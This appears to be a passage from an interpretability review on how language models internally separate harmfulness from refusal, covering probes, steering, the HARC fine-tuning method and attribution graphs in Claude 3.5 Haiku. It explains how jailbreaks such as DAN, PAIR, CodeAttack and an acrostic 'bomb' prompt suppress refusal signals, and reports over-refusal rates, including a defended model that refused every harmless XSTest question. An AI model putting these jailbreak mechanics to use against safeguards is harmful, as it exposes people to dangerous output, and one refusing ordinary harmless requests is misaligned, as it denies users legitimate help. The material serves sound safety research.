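At layer 27, three kinds of successful jailbreak affected the two directions differently. "DAN" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions, activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request until the target model complies, activated only the refusal direction. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, activated neither. The paper concludes that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing at least one of the directions. But the PAIR prompts got harmful answers even though the refusal direction was active,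 so activating that direction at this layer isn't enough to make the model refuse.

Chua and colleagues also looked for both signals in the first 32 tokens of the reply. For harmfulness, they subtracted the average activation for harmless replies from the average for harmful replies, which they elicited by ablating the refusal direction. For refusal, they subtracted the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals. Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on both directions, like replies to ordinary harmful prompts, and replies to CodeAttack prompts fell in between. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, even when it did not recognize the harm in the request.

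The reply direction for harmfulness may track any text that discusses danger, including a warning, rather than only harmful content. At layer 27, its cosine similarity with the reply direction for refusal is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Given how the researchers computed the directions, a positive similarity means that refusals lie further along the harmfulness direction than harmful replies do. A direction that tracked only harmful content should give the opposite result.

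In Qwen, the harmfulness direction in the reply is also more similar to the refusal direction in the reply than to the harmfulness direction in the prompt, where the similarity is 0.31. Among the five model families the paper tested, Llama and Gemma separated harmfulness and refusal most clearly at the prompt, and Mistral and Qwen least clearly.

### Training both signals to rise together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method based on these measurements. Its aim is to make the refusal signal rise whenever the harm signal does. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the equivalent for refusal at the template token. For a harmful prompt, training reduces

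$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is zero once both similarities reach the margin $m$. With a margin of 0.3 and similarities of 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.2, all of it from refusal. For a harmless prompt, training penalizes any positive similarity with either direction. The same terms apply to the reply. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its word predictions on harmless ones close to the original model's.

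Chua and colleagues tested the method against four jailbreaks and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives the average success rate of the four jailbreaks, the rate for CodeAttack alone, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused, and the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | All four attacks | CodeAttack | Over-refusal | General ability |
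|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters in both models without increasing over-refusal on XSTest or reducing general ability. Some other methods blocked more attacks but made the models much less useful. One of them, RepBend, lowered the success rate in Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless question in XSTest.

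The results don't show how much of the gain comes from coupling. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks. HARC's larger advantage was in over-refusal, but much of that could come from the term that keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts unchanged, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked. The formula rewards each signal separately and has no term that makes one depend on the other. Training still changed the geometry as intended. The two directions became more similar in the trained layers, and DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards ordinary harmful ones.

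CodeAttack prompts stayed close to harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that their method can only amplify an existing harm signal, and these prompts produce almost none. In Llama 3.1 70B, HARC reduced the success rates of the other three attacks to below 1%, but CodeAttack still succeeded 24.2% of the time, down from 68.8%. Anyone who has the model's weights can also easily remove the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

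### A harm axis shared by six languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. They may fail to detect the harm, or detect it but fail to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, investigated this in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They used 100 pairs of prompts, each a malicious request and a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

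A probe identified the language of a prompt 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for different languages were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language.

This supports prediction (b) of the compression claim, that the representation of harm persists across languages. Each malicious request was paired with a similar harmless one, so topic is a less likely explanation than in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. But the same requests were translated into every language, so the high similarity doesn't show that requests about fraud and weapons share a direction. The harm signal was stronger in English, where the difference between the averages had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

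Kompella and Mahajan derived their refusal direction by comparing replies that refused with replies that complied. Their two directions therefore come from different contrasts, unlike the two that Chua and colleagues computed from the prompt. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm axis, with an absolute similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 late in the network, at layer 18.

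The harm axis still had a causal effect on refusal. When the researchers added it at layer 10 for a single step, refusal words became more likely, but the effect was gone by the last layer. When they added it at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size restored about 13% of refusals. Steering worked well up to layer 10 and then weakened, which suggests the model settles on a response around layer 11 or 12. Adding the refusal axis didn't reliably produce refusals, though the researchers tried it on only a few requests.

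In this model, a signal for harm precedes the response and influences it, which supports prediction (c). This evidence comes from only one reasoning model. The paper compared its results with a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that model doesn't reason before it replies, so the comparison couldn't test the paper's account of how refusal builds up during generation.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using harmfulness directions in 23 languages. However, it reads them at the final token, so they may partly reflect refusal if that token belongs to the chat template.

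In Sarvam-30B, English and the Indian languages shared 43% of the combined set of experts most associated with harm at layer 11, but only 3% at layer 18, about what chance would produce. The languages share harm detection but use almost entirely different experts near the output, so the same harm signal can lead to a refusal in one language but not in another.

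## Whether different kinds of harm share one subspace

The similar harmfulness directions in Sarvam-30B came from the same harms in six languages, so they don't test prediction (a) of the compression claim, which is about different harms. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reported variation between risk categories, but this could come from differences in topic. Other studies have compared more kinds of harm, and most found a large shared component. How much of that component represents harm depends on which harmless prompts the researchers used for comparison.

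### Fifty-five probes in Llama 3.1 8B

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm. These come from CatQA, a collection of harmful questions with 11 categories of five kinds each. The kinds include racial hate, employment scams and weapons, but also lobbying and tax planning, which aren't ordinarily considered dangerous.

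Each probe learned to separate 10 harmful prompts of one kind from 10 harmless Alpaca prompts. It read the output of the attention part of a layer instead of the residual stream, because this gave slightly better results. For an activation $x$, the probe for kind $k$ computes

$$f_k(x) = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The weight vector $w_k$ then serves as the direction for that kind of harm.

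The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data from the same collections. This is a weak test, because holding out 10% of 20 prompts leaves only two for testing. If the researchers split the data by token instead, the test tokens came from prompts whose other tokens were used to train the probe.

For each layer, Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix, split it into perpendicular components with a singular value decomposition and calculated its effective rank. At a threshold of 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, which means the 55 probes there pointed in almost the same direction. Probes in Qwen2 7B also had an effective rank of 1, but only at lower thresholds.

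Shah and colleagues then ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still right about 87% of the time. Their weight vectors were less alike than the original probes', and their effective rank was 1 in every layer only when the threshold was lowered to 84%. Shah and colleagues suggest that each kind of harm may have further, nonlinear structure.

A simpler explanation is that the first probe missed part of the difference between the groups. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by (1, 1), with little variation within each group. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies everything correctly. Ablating its direction, (1, 0), leaves a difference of (0, 1), so a second probe can succeed using the other coordinate. Yet the whole difference lies along the single vector (1, 1), and ablating that vector would leave a linear probe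 nothing to use. The second probes' success therefore shows that the first set of directions was incomplete, but not that harm has more than one dimension.

The probes did much worse on new data. The researchers combined all 55 into one classifier, which flagged a prompt if any probe was positive, and tested it on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. In the early and late layers, the classifier tended to call HarmBench requests safe. Accuracy on HarmBench was even lower in Qwen2. Under prediction (d), a shared representation of harm should extend to harms outside the sample, but these directions often missed even ordinary harmful requests from a second dataset.

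The interventions don't establish that the model uses the shared direction to recognize harm. The original Llama model gave safe replies to 89 of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. Ablating either the strongest component or all 55 directions raised this to 91. If the model needed these directions to recognize harm, ablating them should have reduced the number of safe replies.

Steering had a larger effect. Subtracting the strongest component, while keeping each activation's length constant, raised the share of safe replies to 100% with a small drop in MMLU score. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a jailbreak prompt over many rounds, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

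The direction of the effect in Llama is surprising if the component represents harm. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted their harmfulness direction, the model judged a request about bombs harmless, which should make it more willing to answer. The effect in Llama may differ because a singular vector has no natural sign, so subtracting it could push activations either way. The result shows that the component affects behaviour, but not what it represents.

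### How a shared comparison group can produce rank 1

All 55 probes used Alpaca as the harmless comparison. As in the comparison of eleven kinds of refusal, this alone could make the directions similar. The effect on rank is easiest to see with difference-in-means directions. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for harm $k$, $\mu_0$ the average for the harmless prompts, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the $\mu_k$. The direction for harm $k$, before scaling, is

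$$v_k = \mu_k - \mu_0 = \underbrace{(\bar\mu - \mu_0)}_{c} + \underbrace{(\mu_k - \bar\mu)}_{d_k}.$$

The vector $c$ is the same for every kind of harm, and $d_k$ distinguishes kind $k$ from the rest. The $d_k$ add up to zero by construction. Suppose also that $c$ has length 5 and is at right angles to every $d_k$, and that each $d_k$ has length 1. By Pythagoras, each $v_k$ has squared length $5^2 + 1^2 = 26$, of which 25 lies along $c$. A single direction therefore accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the total squared length, so the effective rank at the 95% threshold is 1.

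The other 4% can still span as many as 54 dimensions, one fewer than the 55 vectors $d_k$, because the vectors have to add up to zero. A model could therefore represent every kind of harm differently even when the effective rank is 1.

The vector $c$ is the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one, so it includes everything that separates CatQA from Alpaca, including length, phrasing and typical subject matter as well as harm. Suppose $c$ has a harm component and a style component at right angles to each other. Comparing each kind of harm with harmless prompts in the same style would cancel the style component. The table gives the effective rank with and without style matching, assuming that matching doesn't change the $d_k$ and that their energy is spread evenly over 54 dimensions.

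| Length of shared harm component | Length of style component | Effective rank with one harmless set | Effective rank with matched harmless sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 52 |

In the middle row, 9 of the 10 units of energy for each kind of harm are still shared after matching, or 90%. Each of the other 54 dimensions holds about 0.19%, so reaching 95% takes 27 more dimensions. In the last row, the kinds of harm have nothing in common as harms, but the single harmless set still produces an effective rank of 1.

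This calculation describes a possible artefact but doesn't refute Shah and colleagues' result, because they used probe weights rather than differences in means. However, if a logistic probe starts with all its weights at zero and is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its first training step is exactly along the difference in means. Later steps and a random starting point would change the weights, so the artefact could carry over to them in full, in part or hardly at all.

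Some of the paper's other findings suggest that the common direction includes more than harm. The researchers ranked words from 300 prompts by how strongly they activated each probe. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Probes for a shared concept of harm would also have top words in common, but one would expect those words to relate to harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) likewise concluded that probes for malicious requests had learned superficial patterns.

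Shah and colleagues also tested whether the differences between the probes were meaningful. They sorted the weight vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The score averaged 0.0003 across the layers, with a maximum of 0.072. The phishing probe was therefore no more likely to be grouped with the identity theft probe than with an unrelated one. Because each kind of harm had 10 prompts, the $d_k$ in this experiment may be mostly noise.

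### Matched prompts for eleven categories

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the same 11 categories but paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and in a similar form. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis at scale, and the harmless one asks for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each category and another 100 drawn from all of them, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

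At the instruction token, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each category and a general harm vector from the mixed pairs. They then removed each category vector's component along the general one. The remainder, which the paper calls a category residual, corresponds to $d_k$ in the calculation above. If the categories share one representation of harm and otherwise differ only in topic, adding a residual to a harmless request shouldn't make the model represent the request as harmful.

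The researchers tested the residuals with Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which the model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The researchers scaled all the residuals to the same length, so differences in length can't explain these results. The categories ranked very similarly across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

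Topic may still account for part of the effect. The harmless counterpart of a pornographic screenplay is a romantic drama, so the residual for adult content probably contains a signal for sexual material itself. A model that has learned to treat sexual material as harmful would answer "Certainly" because of that signal.

The effect on refusal was less consistent. Adding the hate residual in Qwen increased "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity increased "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of them. This is further evidence that judging a request harmful and refusing it are partly separate, and suggests that the link between them varies by category.

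Park and colleagues chose the length of the residuals they added, so their experiment shows what effects the residuals can have but not how much they contribute when a model reads an ordinary prompt. They added each residual at 0.25 times the length of the general harm vector in Gemma and Llama, and at 0.6 times in Qwen, which hardly responded to the lower setting. In the example with lengths 5 and 1, these settings would add 1.25 and 3 units along a direction where the residual normally has length 1.

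In another experiment, the researchers added a residual at one layer and measured how closely the activations in later layers aligned with the general harm vector. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, even though the residuals were at right angles to the general vector at the layer where they were added. Later layers can therefore turn a signal for one kind of harm into a more general one.

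One would expect this pattern if models detect several kinds of harm separately and then combine them into a category. But the model refused every harmful prompt used to compute the general vector and answered every harmless one, so the vector may include part of the signal for refusal. The residuals could then be converging on the response, as the output claim predicts.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as an agent paying an invoice that the user had only asked it to review, and found no shared direction. Each direction came from its own matched pairs, and the cosine similarity between the two stayed near zero through most layers of a Qwen and a Llama model. Unstable estimates don't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same data had similarities of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. However, the tool-use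 pairs contained identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. The tool-use direction may therefore represent a mismatch between a call and its description more than a kind of harm.

### Seven kinds of harm during the training of Olmo 3 7B

If safety training creates the shared component, a model's representations of different kinds of harm should become more alike as it learns to refuse. Researchers tested this in Olmo 3 7B, using 39 checkpoints released by its developers, from the untrained network to the finished chat model.

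At each checkpoint, they computed difference-in-means directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They used 1,000 harmful prompts for each kind, so the directions should be much less noisy than those from 10 prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from a balanced mixture.

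The seven directions overlapped at every checkpoint but remained distinct. The directions for drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were fairly close together. Privacy violation stayed the furthest from the others, with hate speech and discrimination in between.

The same harmless prompts, again from Alpaca, were used throughout, so some of the overlap could come from the shared comparison group. The differences are more informative because sharing a comparison group makes directions look more alike. Some of the differences could still come from topic, since questions about personal data use different words from questions about robbery and assault.

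Much of the geometry formed before the model could have learned what harm is. The similarity between the direction for each kind of harm and the general direction changed sharply in about the first 1,000 training steps, then stayed nearly constant for the rest of pretraining. Some of the grouping was already present in the untrained network, whose weights are random, so it can only come from the wording and form of the prompts. These also helped the directions separate harmful from harmless prompts before any training.

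The directions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, and this change mostly persisted through preference training and into the finished model. The directions for privacy violation and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction during supervised fine-tuning. This training teaches the model to respond to different harms in the same way, which might bring their representations closer together.

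The timing alone doesn't establish this. The researchers didn't know how many training steps separated the two checkpoints, so the change may look large because the gap was long. All seven directions also changed in nearly the same way, and throughout training the average activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same points as the averages for harmful ones. The researchers therefore attribute most of the change to a reorganization of the whole activation space rather than to new learning about particular harms.

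They also used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished model on an equal mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions. Adding a direction from late pretraining or after made it refuse far more often, and in some cases refuse nearly everything. Subtracting these same directions lowered refusal only modestly. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the replies incoherent or had no reliable effect. Those from fine-tuned checkpoints were the most effective, even in small amounts.

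The researchers take the asymmetry between adding and subtracting as a sign that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal. The asymmetry would make sense if any of several signals could trigger a refusal. For example, if a model refuses whenever a general harm signal or a privacy signal is above a threshold, raising the general signal makes it refuse everything, but lowering that signal doesn't stop it from refusing privacy requests.

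There are also more ordinary explanations. Refusal had room to rise by 69 percentage points but to fall by only 31. The intervention also changed only one layer, so later layers could have rebuilt the signal from other tokens. Arditi and colleagues almost eliminated refusal by ablating a direction at every layer, and they had chosen that direction for its effect on refusal.

### Weights that support harmful answers of several kinds

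Similar directions don't prove that a model uses the same machinery for different harms. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by removing weights, the individual numbers that a model learns in training. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight $W$ contributed to them, using the score

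$$W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This came to about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights.

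Orgad and colleagues found that weights identified from one kind of harm also supported the others. Removing the weights for malware, for instance, substantially reduced harmful answers about physical harm, hate speech and adult content. The researchers excluded prompts that belonged to both the kind of harm used to find the weights and the kind being tested. In Qwen2.5 14B, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, but their overlap with the weights for a harmless task, answering trivia questions, was close to zero.

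This is causal evidence that several kinds of harm share a component, and a common comparison group can't explain the result. But the component supports writing harmful answers rather than recognizing harmful requests, because the models could still identify such requests and explain the risks after the removal. Even when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so the shared weights do more than choose between refusing and answering.

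Training seems to make this component more distinct. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, removing the weights used for harmful responses reduced general ability less in the chat models than in the corresponding base models. Across the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, harmful and harmless abilities gradually became more separate, especially after preference training. Orgad and colleagues call this "mechanistic compression". It differs from the compression claim, which requires a shared representation of the situation before the model plans its reply.

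### Ten categories at the last prompt token

If a model reduced every harmful request to a single signal before replying, information about the kind of harm should be weak or absent where the reply begins. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for this information at the last token of the full prompt in Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a linear readout on 10,583 prompts to identify ten categories of harm, then tested it on another 982. All the prompts were harmful, so the readout couldn't succeed just by detecting that a prompt was harmful.

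| Category | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hate | 0.972 |
| Privacy | 0.963 |
| Criminal planning | 0.961 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.949 |
| Sexual content | 0.943 |
| Profanity | 0.938 |
| Controlled substances | 0.937 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.918 |
| Violence | 0.904 |
| Harassment | 0.889 |

These results come from block 22 of the model's 28, which worked best on a separate validation set. The average AUROC for predicting the kind of harm was 0.937, compared with 0.497 when the researchers shuffled the labels. At the same token, just before the first word of the reply, another linear readout predicted refusal with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in each of seven models.

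Much of the category information may reflect the words in a request more than an understanding of harm. The average AUROC was already 0.903 at block 0, the first layer. The last prompt token belongs to the template and is the same for every request, so the information must have reached it through a single round of attention. One round is enough to collect words such as "gun" or "cocaine" from the request, but it can do little to infer what the user intends.

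A probe can be highly accurate in this test even when the effective rank is 1, because effective rank measures energy and a probe needs only a reliable difference. In the earlier calculation, the directions that distinguish the kinds of harm hold just 4% of the energy, and two kinds are about 1.4 units apart. If prompts of the same kind have a standard deviation of only 0.1 units along the line between the two kinds, the kinds are 14 standard deviations apart and a probe can tell them apart almost perfectly. A low effective rank therefore doesn't mean that the model has discarded the differences.

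The readout also does not show that the model uses the category to decide whether to refuse. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". The category has no visible effect on that opening, though the model could use it later in the reply to explain what is wrong with the request.

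## A general harmful-request feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Linear readouts taken just before Qwen's reply could recover both the kind of harm and the coming refusal, but not how the model gets from one to the other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace that path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found features for particular dangers that activate more general features for harmful requests, which then activate features for refusing. These connections between specific harms and a general category support the compression claim more directly than similar directions do.

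### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that led a model to produce a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention component and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a computation instead of reconstructing an activation. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and the researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them.

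For each prompt, the researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLPs and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. They also add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature for dangerous chemical mixtures has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a harmful-request feature, so it contributes 2. A feature for user requests contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an error term contributes 0.4. The harmful-request feature receives a total of 3, two-thirds of it from the danger feature.

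A full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps only the most influential parts. With the default settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the original model.

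### From bleach and ammonia to a refusal

The main example is a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku would advertise either product alone but refused to advertise them together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. The model therefore has to combine the two words to detect the danger. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I".

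Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning activated features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals. The danger features activated features for harmful requests from a user, then features for an assistant refusing, and finally features that made "I" likely at the start of a refusal. The authors note that the boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. The danger features also supported a group of features for warning the user, but the refusal and assistant-role features suppressed this group.

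The researchers then suppressed three groups of features in the original model, one at a time, and reported the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | More like a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| User and assistant roles | An immediate warning not to mix the two |

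The first result indicates that the refusal depended on the specific danger. The second shows that the general category is separate from the knowledge behind it. Without the harmful-request features, Haiku no longer refused immediately, but its knowledge of the danger still affected what it wrote. A model can therefore use a general category to decide how to respond and still keep the details of the harm.

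Lindsey and colleagues call these changes ablations, but they set the features to −2 or −3 times their original activations, which is closer to steering in the opposite direction than to removing the features. Each result is also one reply to one prompt. The method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the internal effects of an intervention, so the researchers regard changes in the model's replies as the most important test.

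### Many harms feeding one feature

The researchers checked whether other harms activate the same general features by using the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect each other across prompts. They often found features for particular harms, including assassination, blackmail and criminals, among the inputs to a general harmful-request feature. Tracing that feature's outputs led them to refusal features deeper in the model. They also made attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused.

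This is evidence for prediction (a) of the compression claim, that different harms share a representation before the model plans its reply. The evidence doesn't depend on a shared set of harmless prompts, which may have made the harm directions in other experiments look alike. But the toy model with separate detectors for weapons, fraud and stalking would produce a similar graph, with several harms connected to one refusal axis. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether Haiku's shared features represent the request or the coming refusal.

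Haiku's harmful-request features are labelled that way because they are most active when a user asks for something harmful. In the training conversations, however, refusals usually follow such requests, so a feature that predicted refusal would be active on many of the same texts. Where the features are active doesn't settle whether they represent harm or refusal either. They are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's reply, which are template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that activations on such tokens in other models tracked refusal more closely than harm.

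The influential features also formed several loose groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues infer that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. This inference fits the concept cones of Wollschläger and colleagues and the shared core of features in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The word "general" therefore describes what the features respond to and doesn't imply that they occupy one dimension.

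### What fine-tuning may have added

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general category of harmful requests. Their evidence is that features for specific harms were mostly active in the kind of text used for pretraining, whereas the general features were typically active in conversations between a user and an assistant. Dictionaries of features learned only from pretraining text also contained very few refusal features.

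The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis in the paper's section on refusals, but in the discussion they say more firmly that the model "appears to have formed a new abstraction" through fine-tuning. They studied the finished model and didn't trace the same requests before and after fine-tuning. A dictionary can learn only features that its training text activates often enough, so one trained on pretraining text could miss a harmful-request feature that the base model already had. This is a serious possibility because Arditi and colleagues found that harmful instructions already aligned with the refusal direction in base models. In Olmo 3, the directions for different harms changed most during supervised fine-tuning, but so did the activation space as a whole.

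If the hypothesis is right, whether safety training covers an unforeseen danger depends on how the connections form. If fine-tuning connects each harm separately, a harm missing from the training data could remain unconnected. If it instead connects something the harms already have in common, new harms would be included automatically. The traces don't show which happens, because the researchers didn't test a kind of harm they knew was missing from fine-tuning. The bleach example isn't such a test, since warnings about mixing household chemicals are common and may have appeared in the safety training.

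### A request that Haiku recognized too late

Another case study suggests that the general features become active only once Haiku represents the harmful subject of a request. The prompt spelled "bomb" with the initials of four words and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote "BOMB", began to give instructions and refused only in the next sentence. According to the attribution graph, Haiku had assembled the word from separate letters without first representing a bomb.

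Once the word "bomb" had appeared in the text, features for bombs became active, but those for harmful requests mostly did not. The two best candidates for a harmful-request feature reached only about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reach on a direct question about making a bomb. The researchers then activated a feature for *making* a bomb at this point, at ten times the strength it reached later. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. The harmful-request features therefore seem to respond to what the user is asking for rather than to the topic alone.

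When Haiku wrote "To make a bomb", the features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of the level they reached when the question was asked directly, but the probability of starting a refusal was still only about 5%. The refusal came after the sentence ended, when harmful-request features combined with features for a new sentence. The bomb-making features alone were thus not enough to interrupt a reply that had already begun.

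### What the graphs leave out

The researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 200 SORRY-Bench graphs are broader evidence, but the researchers used them to find influential features and didn't repeat the bleach interventions on all 200 prompts.

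Every graph includes error terms, which can't be interpreted and whose causes are hard to trace. They make the substitute network's output match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt, so this match isn't evidence that the two networks work in the same way. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so this figure describes fairly difficult cases.

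The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. In the bomb example, suppressing the new-sentence features made Haiku refuse directly when the researchers kept its attention patterns fixed, but Haiku continued to comply when those patterns could change. An important part of the decision therefore depended on changes in attention that the graph didn't include.

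A transcoder can also reproduce a model's output through different steps from those the model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged the change. This error would shorten the path from danger to refusal, so it doesn't explain why Lindsey and colleagues found several steps. But the graph may skip further steps, and some of its direct connections may not exist in Haiku.

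### Harm features and refusal features in two open models

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar order in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from features that point nearly along the refusal direction. For each of seven kinds of harm, they kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal. Seven features appeared in all seven lists in Gemma, and ten did in Llama.

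Suppressing the common features made the models answer harmful requests more often than suppressing the features specific to one kind of harm did, even when the requests involved that harm. The authors therefore call the common features refusal features and the others harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%, although the random sets were 100 times larger.

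Both models have specific features that influence shared ones, as Haiku does. But Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how many lists they appeared in, not by what they represent, so a general harmful-request feature would appear in every list and count as a refusal feature. The experiment supports the structure of the Haiku circuit but doesn't show whether the shared features represent a category of request or the start of a response. The search also began near the refusal direction, so it would have missed any harm features that point elsewhere.

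Jailbreaks provide some evidence that the two sets differ. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on successful jailbreaks than on plainly worded versions of the same requests, while the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the drops were 73% and 49%, a smaller gap.

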